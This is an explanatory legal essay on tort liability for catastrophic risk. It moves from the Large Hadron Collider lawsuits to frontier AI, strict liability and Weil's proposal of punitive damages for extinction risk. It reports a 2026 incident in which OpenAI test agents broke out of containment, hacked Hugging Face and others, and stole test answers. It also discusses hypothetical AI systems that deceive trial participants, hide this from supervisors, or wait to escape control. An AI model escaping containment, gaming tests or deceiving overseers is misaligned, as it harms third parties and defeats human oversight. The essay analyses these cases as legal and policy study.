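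The plaintiffs in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) sued CERN and several American agencies in Hawaii. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case on 26 September without deciding whether the collider was safe. According to Physics World, the judge held that American funding and participation did not give her jurisdiction under the environmental law they had invoked. The United States contributed only about 10% of the collider's funding.

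Wagner appealed, and in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) the Ninth Circuit ruled against him, this time for lack of standing. To have standing in an American federal court, a plaintiff must have a personal stake in the dispute. He must show that he has suffered or will suffer an injury, that the defendant's conduct caused or will cause it, and that a ruling in his favour would probably prevent or remedy it.

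The judges found that Wagner failed on all three points. A future injury counts only if there is a "credible threat" of it, and he had alleged merely that the experiments might have bad consequences. The American government had not caused the danger, because CERN owned and ran the collider and the United States was only an observer on its council. Finally, an order against the American agencies would not have stopped the experiments. Only CERN could do that, and the court had no power over CERN because nobody had properly served it with the lawsuit.

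Duke Power's neighbours had been able to sue before any accident because the nuclear plants would affect them even in normal operation, but Wagner could point to no such effect. The Supreme Court had also become stricter in 2009, when it ruled that an environmental group could not sue merely because some of its many members were statistically likely to be affected. *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (Mank, 2011) examines that decision, and Mank had earlier argued that a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test.

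The government had also made a stranger argument. Tan reports that it claimed the injury was not personal to the plaintiff, because the collider could hurt him only by destroying the whole world. The Ninth Circuit was right not to rely on this argument. Death is a personal injury even when everyone else dies too, and the argument would let people challenge a danger to one town but not a danger to every town.

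### Courts in Europe

The Swiss suit also failed, because treaties with France and Switzerland protect CERN from legal process in both countries. An application to the European Court of Human Rights did not stop the experiments either.

In February 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a German woman living in Zurich. She argued that the state's duty to protect life required the German government to use its influence at CERN to stop the experiments. The judges held that she first had to explain coherently how the collider could cause the disaster she feared, and that general distrust of established physics was not enough. The size of the feared damage did not excuse her from doing so, because otherwise anyone could block any research by imagining a terrible enough result.

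To pass this threshold, a plaintiff would need a plausible mechanism for the disaster, however frightening the story, but would not need to establish a probability. Even a tiny chance of disaster might be enough.

### A tiny chance of losing everything

None of these courts decided whether the experiments were too dangerous. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, asked what a judge should do if a case like Wagner's reached that question.

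An American plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until trial, must normally show that he is likely to win, that he will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour him. The end of the world would be irreparable harm, but it did not seem likely. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe*, the physicist Sean Carroll put the chance of such a black hole at far below one in a trillion trillion.

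A judge could try to apply something like the Hand formula, and stop the experiment if the probability $p$ of disaster, multiplied by the loss $L$, exceeds the cost $C$ of stopping it:

$$p \times L > C$$

If $L$ is infinite, any probability above zero justifies an injunction, and the judge would have to stop nearly everything, including activities that might prevent a different catastrophe. A finite $L$ gives a less absurd answer. Valuing each of 8 billion lives at $10 million makes $L$ equal to $80 quadrillion, leaving out future generations. If stopping the collider costs $1 billion, the injunction is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 80 million. Carroll's estimate is so far below this that the expected loss is less than a cent.

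But his estimate assumes that the physics behind it is right. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety argument contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1 million. The overall chance of disaster is then about 1 in 1 billion, and the expected loss is $80 million, so the experiment should go ahead. But if the chance of disaster given a mistake is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $8 billion, and the judge should stop the experiment. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and more calculations from the same theory would not help to choose between them.

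Johnson therefore proposes that judges examine how far they can trust the people who say the experiment is safe. A judge can't check the physics, but can ask whether the theory is well established, whether the safety work might contain errors, and whether the scientists had reasons to overlook problems. The collider's history gave some cause for concern, because the first reassurance depended on a theory that changed. Physicists originally thought that such machines could not make black holes at all. When new theories suggested that the collider might, they argued that the black holes would evaporate at once. They later added a good argument based on the survival of dense stars, which cosmic rays have been striking for billions of years.

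Independent experts are also hard to find, because most of the people who understand the collider best want to use it. Arvidsson (2023), whose thesis discusses an "ultimate injunction" under English and American law, lists the lack of disinterested experts among the main obstacles.

An obvious objection to Johnson is that physicists' ambition and bad habits do not affect how black holes behave. Almost every large project has supporters with careers at stake, so a judge who gave much weight to evidence about motives and habits could stop far too many projects. Such evidence seems more useful after the plaintiff has described a coherent mechanism of the kind the German judges wanted. Evidence that a laboratory had ignored critics or repeatedly changed its safety case would then be a reason to distrust its very low risk estimates.

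Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, still maintained that courts can and must evaluate such risks, and warned that the framing of the question can protect an experiment from challenge. A judge will probably let the collider run if the question is whether anyone has proved it dangerous, but might stop it if the question is whether anyone has proved it safe without relying on untested theory.

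## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face breach: does frontier AI meet the legal test?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. An agent is a model set up to carry out long tasks independently. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model this one used, but five days later OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. The model broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers instead of solving the test.

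OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident. The company had tried to isolate the test from the internet, and had switched off some safeguards to see what its models could really do. The break-in was mainly the work of a research model that OpenAI uses only internally, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The models also attacked OpenAI's own research systems and used login details that other organisations had left exposed. OpenAI described this behaviour as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

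The known losses were small. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) calls the stolen data "fairly benign" because it consisted of answers to the test. But on 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also broken into several other services, bringing the total to at least four breaches. Porcaro, a law professor at Duke, also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

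Nobody appears to have sued OpenAI over the breach. Porcaro thought someone would eventually ask a court to treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, perhaps after a data breach or a scam, but he named no case. The court's answer could matter a lot because the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Experts told reporters that American law may not cover rogue agents at all.

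### The breach under section 20

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under section 20 of the Third Restatement, the activity at issue would be measuring how well a frontier model can hack. Section 20 covers uncommon activities that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even with reasonable care.

The apparent lack of physical harm would be the biggest obstacle, as Porcaro concedes. Hugging Face lost some data and presumably had to pay people to investigate and repair its systems, but there is no report that the agents injured anyone or damaged physical property.

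Strict liability requires that the activity create a serious risk of physical harm and that the plaintiff have suffered physical harm. Hugging Face might persuade a court that the risk is serious, because an agent that can break into a technology company can perhaps break into a hospital. If one test in 100 ended in an escape, and one escape in 1,000 disabled a hospital's equipment and killed ten patients, each test would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing ten people. Even if the court thought that risk high enough, Hugging Face would lose, because it suffered only a data breach. If patients did die, their families could sue under the same rule.

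Hugging Face might have trouble with a negligence claim for the same reason. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) points out that people have a duty to avoid causing others purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, for example, the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors in 2024, calls this gap a "remedial black hole". He wants courts to fill it by requiring developers to guard against agents doing things that would be crimes or deliberate torts if a person did them, which would surely include breaking into another company's computers.

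Foreseeability would be easier to show. The test was designed to measure how well models attack software, so OpenAI knew it was dealing with a potentially dangerous skill. It also had earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's report, in May its agents started using an internal tool in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they caused an outage by compromising the same tool. A company that repeated the mistake now would find it even harder to argue that the risk was unforeseeable, because by late August, as LawAI (2026) noted, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents.

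It is much less clear that the danger would have remained if OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Porcaro calls the incident a perfect example of an ultrahazardous activity because OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards, but that reason sounds more like an argument for negligence. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If those guardrails could also have stopped the agents in time, the breach resembles the tank car leak that Posner thought care could have prevented.

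A jury would want to know why OpenAI had not used them. Courts treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and his co-authors explained in Lawfare. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in this way.

But section 20 concerns the activity as a whole, and Boston found that the outcome of such cases often depends on how the judge describes the activity. A careful company can make "testing software" very safe. If the activity is "testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off", the company can't turn the safeguards back on without changing what the test measures. It has to rely on containing the agents, and nobody yet knows how reliably even a careful company can do that. Porcaro's general point is therefore better than his example. He argues that guardrails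 will always be imperfect because models accept almost any input and the field changes so quickly.

How the activity is described also affects whether it counts as common. Using AI is very common, but few organisations were running models this good at hacking. Willison reports results that the designers of OpenAI's test published in May 2026, covering 898 problems based on real software weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, and its GPT-5.4 solved 54. None of the other combinations of model and agent software solved as many as 15. OpenAI might compare itself to a gas company, whose pipes count as common because they reach most homes, but the public has no such connection to a laboratory's internal hacking test.

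Finally, OpenAI was running the agents itself, and no outsider misused the model. OpenAI was therefore closer to a company that blasts with dynamite than to a shop that sells it. In this respect, Hugging Face has a better argument for strict liability than most people AI might harm.

### A model that helps someone make a pathogen

Now suppose a company releases a model with good safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. A user gets around them, makes a virus and releases it, and 10,000 people die. Their families sue the company.

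The physical harm is not in doubt, and OpenAI could hardly call it unforeseeable. Ramakrishnan notes that in February 2025 the company reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In June 2026 it reported that one of its models had reached that level.

The families would also have to show that the risk was "highly significant", but nobody knows how likely such an attack was. If the chance was 1 in 10,000 per year, the model would cause an average of one death a year, fewer than many ordinary products cause. A court might still give weight to the size of the possible disaster. In the *Exner* dynamite case, Augustus Hand relied on Holmes's view that a possible great danger can count for as much as a probable smaller one.

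Section 20 of the Third Restatement requires that the risk remain even when *all* the actors take reasonable care, and a terrorist who makes a virus isn't taking reasonable care. Read literally, the section therefore seems to exclude deliberate misuse, however well the company knew that it might happen. The drafters took the same view of guns. In a comment that Ramakrishnan quotes, they wrote that the danger is not the sale of guns "but rather their improper use".

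The families might do better in a state that follows the Second Restatement, because its factor about reasonable care does not mention other people's behaviour. They could argue that no added safeguard would have stopped every determined user. But the company could then argue that the model's value to the community outweighs its dangers, a factor only under the Second Restatement.

An accident would raise a different problem. If a vaccine researcher used the model to alter a virus, and the virus escaped from the laboratory despite every precaution, the wording about all actors would be no obstacle, because everyone would have taken care. But a court would probably regard the laboratory's work with the virus, rather than the release of the model, as the dangerous activity.

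The families must also prove that the attacker would probably have failed without this model. That gets harder as more models become able to help. If he could have used any of five other models, the company will argue that its model made no difference.

### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance, thinks the law should treat frontier AI development like blasting. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares the victims of frontier AI to someone struck by rubble from a neighbour's dynamite, or someone whose hand was bitten off by a neighbour's pet tiger. He accepts that covering software development would significantly extend the existing rule, but he thinks the extension fits the reasons for the rule.

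Weil's main argument is that negligence law doesn't cover harms that no known precaution would have prevented. A plaintiff has to identify something the defendant should have done differently. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that some AI failures will come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In those cases the developer wasn't careless, so the victims get nothing. Strict liability exists to cover this residual risk. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a practising lawyer, similarly says that negligence may not be an adequate way to deal with harm from rogue agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger.

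Henson thinks that because developers admit they don't know everything their technology can do, it is unfair to make an injured person prove what the developers should have done about it. But section 20 covers only foreseeable risks, and a company might say that it could not foresee what nobody knew. The best answer is probably that a developer can foresee that a new model will do something unexpected and dangerous without knowing what, just as a tiger's owner can foresee that it may bite someone without knowing whom.

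Porcaro's reasons are more practical. In a negligence case, judges and juries may have to study cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care means, and strict liability would spare them that. He also thinks stiff financial penalties would encourage companies to build better safeguards. He suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the whole loss from either. If a penniless scammer used a hosted model to steal $50,000, the victim could recover the full amount from the host. He admits that his proposal does nothing to relieve anxiety about existential risk.

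In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) replies to another legal scholar, Kevin Frazier, who thought it premature to rely on existing tort law while the norms of AI development were still forming. This is a fair objection to negligence, which requires some idea of what a reasonable developer does. It applies less to strict liability, which doesn't depend on such norms once a court or legislature has decided what the rule covers.

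### Sellers, users and common dangers

Ramakrishnan gives the fullest argument on the other side, beginning with why developers should not have to pay for every misuse of their models. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a novice can break into a crypto wallet and empty it, or makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more computers. He thinks virtually no court would make the developer pay in either case, and he is surely right. Weil and Henson can exclude these cases by limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens.

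Ramakrishnan replies that even this narrower rule fits the case law badly, because courts have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. In the Oregon case *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc.* (1985), the court required the danger to be part of the activity itself, not the result of improper use. Posner made a similar distinction when he refused to hold a chemical manufacturer strictly liable for a spill during transport.

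This objection is strong when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because the company gives up control much as a gun maker does. It is weaker when the company runs the model on its own computers and can see each request and refuse to answer. It doesn't apply to an internal test like OpenAI's.

He also expects dangerous capabilities to become common, which would rule out strict liability under the Third Restatement. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in April 2026 that the company's newest model, which had powerful hacking abilities, was "not a special model". Clark expected open-source Chinese models to match those abilities within a year and a half.

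This is a persuasive prediction of how courts would apply the Restatement. If it is also used to justify leaving victims uncompensated, it is open to Shavell's criticism of the common usage condition, because victims would lose their claims just as the danger grew. Ramakrishnan accepts that a legislature could ignore the condition, so he also asks whether strict liability would be a good rule anyway.

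### Where the dangerous capabilities begin

One difficulty is deciding which capabilities the rule would cover. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself and cause thousands of deaths. Such a model may well be abnormally dangerous, but he doubts that anyone could say in a principled way whether the rule should also cover a model that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, or one that finds them only in simple code. The three differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to cause, and so in how good a reason a company needs for releasing them. He thinks a court might as well consider those questions directly, as it would in a negligence case.

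Supporters of strict liability can reply that every category has an unclear edge. Judges have had to decide whether strict liability covers gasoline trailers as it does dynamite, and they kept the rule for dynamite. Once they have classified an activity, they need not weigh its risks and benefits again after each accident. California and New York have also passed laws that require developers to disclose their precautions against certain catastrophic harms, including some cyberattacks, so legislators can describe at least part of the category. But a mistake about the boundary would be more expensive under strict liability than under a disclosure law, because a wrongly covered company might owe billions of dollars instead of having to publish a document.

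### Benefits the developer can't collect

Ramakrishnan's most important argument concerns external benefits, which he expects to be especially large for AI models because they have so many uses. He thinks strict liability would affect thousands of small decisions about what a model will do, as well as the decision to release it. A developer that has to pay whenever someone misuses accurate medical information might train its model to refuse questions about safe doses of a common medicine.

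As a hypothetical example, suppose users ask a model for code that checks websites for weaknesses. Each answer is worth $5 to the public, but the developer earns only 10 cents from it. One answer in a million helps a criminal do $1 million of damage, so the expected harm is $1 per answer. The public therefore gains an average of $4 per answer.

| Rule | What the developer expects per answer | Does the model answer? |
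|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if answering is reasonable | 10-cent gain | Yes |
| Strict liability | 90-cent loss | No |
| Strict liability with a general grant | 90-cent loss, and it keeps the grant either way | No |
| Strict liability with a $4.90 subsidy per answer | $4 gain | Yes |

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, had already replied to this kind of objection much as Shavell does. He would keep strict liability and use grants, tax credits and prizes to support the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan's answer, in the third row of the table, is that a grant may persuade a company to build a useful model but does not make the company more willing to answer a risky question. The government would have to pay a separate subsidy for each kind of answer in each kind of situation. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature would set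 up such a scheme, or that officials could run it well.

I find the answer convincing for ordinary advice and code.

The argument is less convincing where users get most of the benefit, because the developer could charge them more. In the example, if the developer could charge $1 for the answer instead of 10 cents, it would break even. The argument is also weaker for pathogens. Very few people need a model's help to make a dangerous virus, so a developer can refuse those requests without depriving the public of much, although some vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool.

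Hacking is harder to classify, because the same skill also helps people defend computers. Ramakrishnan argues that once many models can hack, releasing another one may help defenders more than attackers. Willison thought the OpenAI breach showed that unequal access to the best models was making software harder to secure.

In a model of this situation, the economist Joshua Gans finds that compensating victims weakens their defences and raises attackers' profits, according to the abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026). A company that expects the AI provider to cover its losses has less reason to spend on security, much as Sykes's farmer had less reason to move his crops. In Gans's model, the best level of liability for providers depends partly on how much competition they face, and he does not conclude that it should be zero.

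Strict liability could also curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' businesses, Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may well prefer to do the work itself.

### Can releasing a model be careless?

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree most directly about whether negligence law can deal with a danger that no precaution would remove. Weil thinks courts would consider only the precautions a developer took with a frontier model, not the decision to build or release it. His argument resembles Shavell's about unnecessary trips.

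Ramakrishnan denies this. If a developer releases a model despite a substantial risk that it will behave dangerously, he sees no reason why a court can't call the release itself careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan doubts that society is as tolerant of companies that release dangerous AI as it is of people who take unnecessary drives.

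He adds that developers don't seem to believe in the defence Weil fears. He found no case in which a developer, sued over a model's dangerous misbehaviour, argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. A jury would probably dislike the first argument, since it amounts to admitting the company released something it could not control.

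Ramakrishnan seems right about what courts can do, although he acknowledges that they sometimes refuse to consider whether a company should have made a product at all. But his reply doesn't cover releases that are dangerous but reasonable because their benefits outweigh the expected harm. If such a release ends in disaster, the victims are in the same position as the careful blaster's neighbour, and only strict liability would compensate them.

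He would probably not find this objection decisive, because he sets aside most questions of fairness between injurer and victim. He suggests that when the possible harm is enormous, preventing it matters more than who pays. For Keating and George Fletcher, the main question is who pays. They therefore disagree with him partly about what tort law is for, and better evidence about AI would not settle that.

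The two rules would differ less in practice if courts adopted another of Ramakrishnan's proposals, a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine. When a model does something clearly wrong, such as stealing or encouraging a teenager to kill himself, the jury could infer from that alone that the developer had been careless. The Washington court in *Siegler* allowed a similar inference from the runaway trailer. Hugging Face could use the doctrine if a court first accepted that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. OpenAI could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful, which it could not do under strict liability.

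Ramakrishnan thinks no version of tort law is enough. Companies that fear lawsuits have a reason not to investigate their models' dangers or publish what they find, and society depends heavily on those companies for that information. Strict liability might reduce this problem somewhat, since a company that must pay whether or not it knew of a danger gains less from staying ignorant. But evidence that it knew could still expose it to punitive damages. He concludes that the government urgently needs to oversee frontier AI before it does harm.

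### Courts and the American Law Institute

No court appears to have ruled on whether developing, testing or releasing frontier AI is abnormally dangerous. Early lawsuits over AI models have mostly concerned chatbots, and several allege that a chatbot encouraged someone to commit suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss one of these cases. The parties agreed to settle it in January 2026, along with four related cases.

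Many arguments in such cases concern product liability, a separate set of rules for defective goods, some of which impose strict liability. Ramakrishnan notes that no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Even if it is a product, those rules might not apply to a model that a company never sold, such as the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. It is drafting principles, which, unlike a Restatement, usually recommend what the law should become. The project does not appear to have produced a final text, and courts would not have to follow one. Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is currently the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

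## Gabriel Weil's proposal: punitive damages for the risk of extinction

Even if courts held frontier AI developers strictly liable, as they do with blasting, a developer could not pay the damages for a large enough disaster, and after human extinction nobody would remain to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for these risks earlier, when one of their systems causes a smaller harm whose damages they can afford. The court would award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victims' losses, to cover the much larger harm that the same conduct had risked.

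His usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. In the version Weil published in August 2024, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each participant gets $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

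Weil calls this kind of case a "warning shot". The system prioritized finishing the trial over honesty, and luckily this came to light in a way that harmed only 100 people. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could escape human control, and the people who deployed this one couldn't have been sure they weren't deploying such a system.

The proposal draws on an older economic argument by A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell that courts should raise damages when injurers often escape paying. If only one victim in ten sues, for example, making the company pay that victim ten times the loss gives it the right incentive overall. A company that causes extinction would always escape paying, so Weil would have courts collect all of that liability in cases where they can still enforce it.

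### From one in a million to $8 trillion

Suppose that releasing a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that a court values each life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use. The expected uncompensable harm, which Weil calls $N$, is

$$N = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 8\text{ billion} \times \$10\text{ million} = \$80\text{ billion}$$

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), Weil uses the same one-in-a-million risk and says the developer should pay a millionth of the value of human extinction, spread across the cases connected with that risk. This gives the right incentive only if a warning shot is certain. If the chance of one is 10%, a developer facing an $80 billion award expects to pay $8 billion. A $10 billion precaution that halved the extinction risk would prevent $40 billion of expected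 harm but save the developer only $4 billion in expected damages.

To correct this, the court has to divide by $q$, the chance that a warning shot happens and leads to an award:

$$\text{punitive damages} = \frac{N}{q}$$

The table shows the result for a developer worth $1 trillion, which can't pay more than that.

| Chance of a warning shot | Award needed | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
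| 100% | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| 10% | $800 billion | $80 billion |
| 1% | $8 trillion | $10 billion |
| 0.1% | $80 trillion | $1 billion |

At 1%, the award is probably more than any AI developer is worth. The developer would then be judgment-proof even in the smaller case, and its incentive would shrink to an eighth of what it should be.

Weil's own formula divides by the payable harm the developer was *expected* to cause, which amounts to the same correction. If a $10 million harm had a 10% chance of happening, the expected harm was $1 million, and dividing by $1 million instead of $10 million makes the awards ten times larger. But he also says that courts could measure the expected harm by the harm the system actually did, which removes the correction. His clinical trial example also leaves it out.

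Weil recognises the underlying limit in his Noema essay. He explains that if there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. If there are only ten, punitive damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks. On the figures above, extinction is an $80 quadrillion loss, so for punitive damages to cover the full risk, a developer that can pay $1 trillion would need to expect 80,000 warning shots for every extinction. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said his understanding was that insurance policies stop at around $10 billion. At that level, the ratio would have to be 8 million to one.

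The proposal also works worst for the most dangerous systems. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000, $N$ is $80 trillion, which no developer could pay even if a warning shot were certain. A $1 trillion developer would save nothing on the award by cutting the risk to 1 in 10,000, because the correct award would still be at least $8 trillion and would bankrupt it. The developer would strongly want to avoid the warning shot, but that is a different aim from avoiding extinction.

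A further problem is that in almost every state, relatives can sue for their own losses when somebody dies, but nobody can recover what the life was worth to the person who died. Weil points out that, taken literally, this rule makes the damages for a quick and painless extinction zero, since no relatives would survive to suffer a loss. He doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would apply the rule so literally, but he would like legislatures to change it.

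### Precautions that prevent both harms

Making a defendant pay for the risk of extinction in a case about a drug trial makes sense only if preventing such cases also makes extinction less likely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil therefore limits punitive damages to cases where the cheapest further precautions against harm that damages could compensate would also tend to reduce the risk of harm that they could not.

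He measures this overlap as an elasticity. If precautions that halve the payable harm also halve the extinction risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the extinction risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2. Suppose the drug-trial system does $10 million of harm by deceiving people and another $10 million by miscalculating doses. Precautions against deception would do a lot to prevent a takeover, so their elasticity is 0.9, but better arithmetic would do very little, so its elasticity is only 0.1. Under Weil's formula, if the awards total $80 billion, the deceived participants receive $72 billion and those given the wrong dose receive $8 billion.

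However, the formula uses elasticity only to divide the money among plaintiffs. If the dosing errors were the system's only harm, those victims would receive the full $80 billion, even though fixing the arithmetic would barely affect the extinction risk. A court would have to apply Weil's condition separately to decide whether to award punitive damages at all.

Economic theory offers some support for the condition. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, model products such as self-driving cars that might also cause an extreme harm too large for full liability. They find that making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can leave society better off, even if the companies then do less research. But when companies can direct research at the extreme risk specifically, no liability rule in the model achieves the ideal result.

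### Estimating the odds

Strict liability has the advantage of working without precise probabilities. Weil's proposal loses this advantage because the jury would need estimates of the chance of extinction, the chance of a warning shot and the overlap between precautions.

Weil suggests using model evaluations to estimate the risk. For each way a system could cause a catastrophe, experts would estimate the chance that it is capable of doing so and the chance that it would do so if it could. If both are 1 in 1,000, the risk from that route is one in a million. Adding up the risks from all the known routes gives a minimum, because there may be others nobody has thought of.

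Such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. If one expert puts the risk at 1 in 100 million and another at 1 in 10,000, $N$ could be anywhere from $800 million to $8 trillion. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be, and before anything has gone wrong. This is a good reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't address the objection that a rule admired because it doesn't require estimating probabilities now depends on estimating a very small one.

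He also argues that juries don't have to be accurate as long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to the average award they expect. But this assumes that developers can pay the highest awards. Suppose the right award is $800 billion, and juries are equally likely to award nothing or $1.6 trillion. The average is correct, but a developer worth $1 trillion expects to pay only $500 billion.

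Hindsight could push awards the other way. Weil wants juries to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at deployment, using the later failure only as evidence of what the developer should have known. A jury that has just heard from 100 people whom an AI system tricked into taking a dangerous drug may find that hard.

### If no warning comes

The most serious objection is that a capable system might give no warning. If it understood that people would shut it down for deceiving trial participants, it might wait until they could no longer do so. Weil accepts that his proposal would work badly if developers expected such warnings to be rare, and says that other policies, such as government approval before release, would then be needed.

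He doesn't think this is likely, though, because he expects some dangerous systems to be short-sighted or to pursue only a narrow task, and others to try to take control too early and fail. He adds that the proposal could work without any lawsuits, as long as developers expected to be sued if they were careless. The 2026 breach at Hugging Face gives him some support, since it exposed dangerous behaviour in OpenAI's agents but did little damage.

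That breach also shows that a near miss may not lead to punitive damages. A court can add them only to an ordinary claim, which Hugging Face might not have. If an AI system took control of several nuclear arsenals and its owners shut it down before it hurt anyone, there might be no plaintiff.

Developers might also make warning shots less likely without reducing the risk of extinction. The $1 trillion developer whose model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction and a 10% chance of causing a warning shot expects to pay $80 billion in punitive damages. If it halves the extinction risk, it saves $40 billion. If it instead trains the model to avoid the small failures that lead to lawsuits, and so cuts the chance of a warning shot to 1%, the correct award rises to $8 trillion. The developer can pay only $1 trillion of that, so it now expects to pay $10 billion. This saves it $70 billion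 but leaves the risk of extinction unchanged.

Weil worries about this and proposes that courts give heavy weight to elasticity, so that developers pay the most for failures that are hard to fix without making the whole system safer. That would help if evaluators could identify those failures, but a model that has learned not to get caught may lead to as few lawsuits as one that has learned to be honest.

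### Recklessness and the Constitution

American law currently allows punitive damages only when a defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Weil would drop this requirement, because a developer can create a large uncompensable risk without being reckless. He doesn't expect judges to agree soon. Courts never adopted Polinsky and Shavell's approach, and in the interview he said that legislatures almost never change tort law to make suing easier. Even the first step in his plan is doubtful. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts were generally unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law.

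The requirement might matter less in the worst cases. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would expose itself to punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it had been unable to reduce the risk.

The U.S. Constitution is a bigger obstacle, because a legislature can't repeal it. The Supreme Court has held that excessive punitive damages deprive a defendant of property without due process of law.

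The most helpful precedent for Weil is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO, an oil and gas company, brought a baseless lawsuit to pressure another company into accepting lower royalties. The victim lost only the $19,000 it spent on legal costs, but the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much. The leading opinion considered the harm the scheme would have done if it had worked, which was probably millions of dollars. It borrowed the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and happens to break only a $10 pair of glasses, where a jury could reasonably award thousands of dollars in punitive damages.

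The man with the gun is very close to Weil's idea of a warning shot, but later decisions are much less favourable to his proposal. *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) concerned an insurer that had refused to settle claims against a customer after a fatal car accident. The Court rejected punitive damages of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensatory damages. It said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensatory damages would rarely satisfy due process. That suggests a limit of about $90 million in the drug-trial case, where the participants lost $10 million. Weil's $2 billion is 200 times their losses, and $800 billion would be 80,000 times.

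*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a bigger obstacle to Weil's proposal. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit. It also said that the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was potential harm *to the plaintiff*. Each of the 100 clinical trial participants faced a one-in-a-million chance of death. At $10 million per life, that is an expected loss of $10 each, so together they could claim $1,000 on that basis. Nearly all of the $80 billion is for the risk to people who are not plaintiffs.

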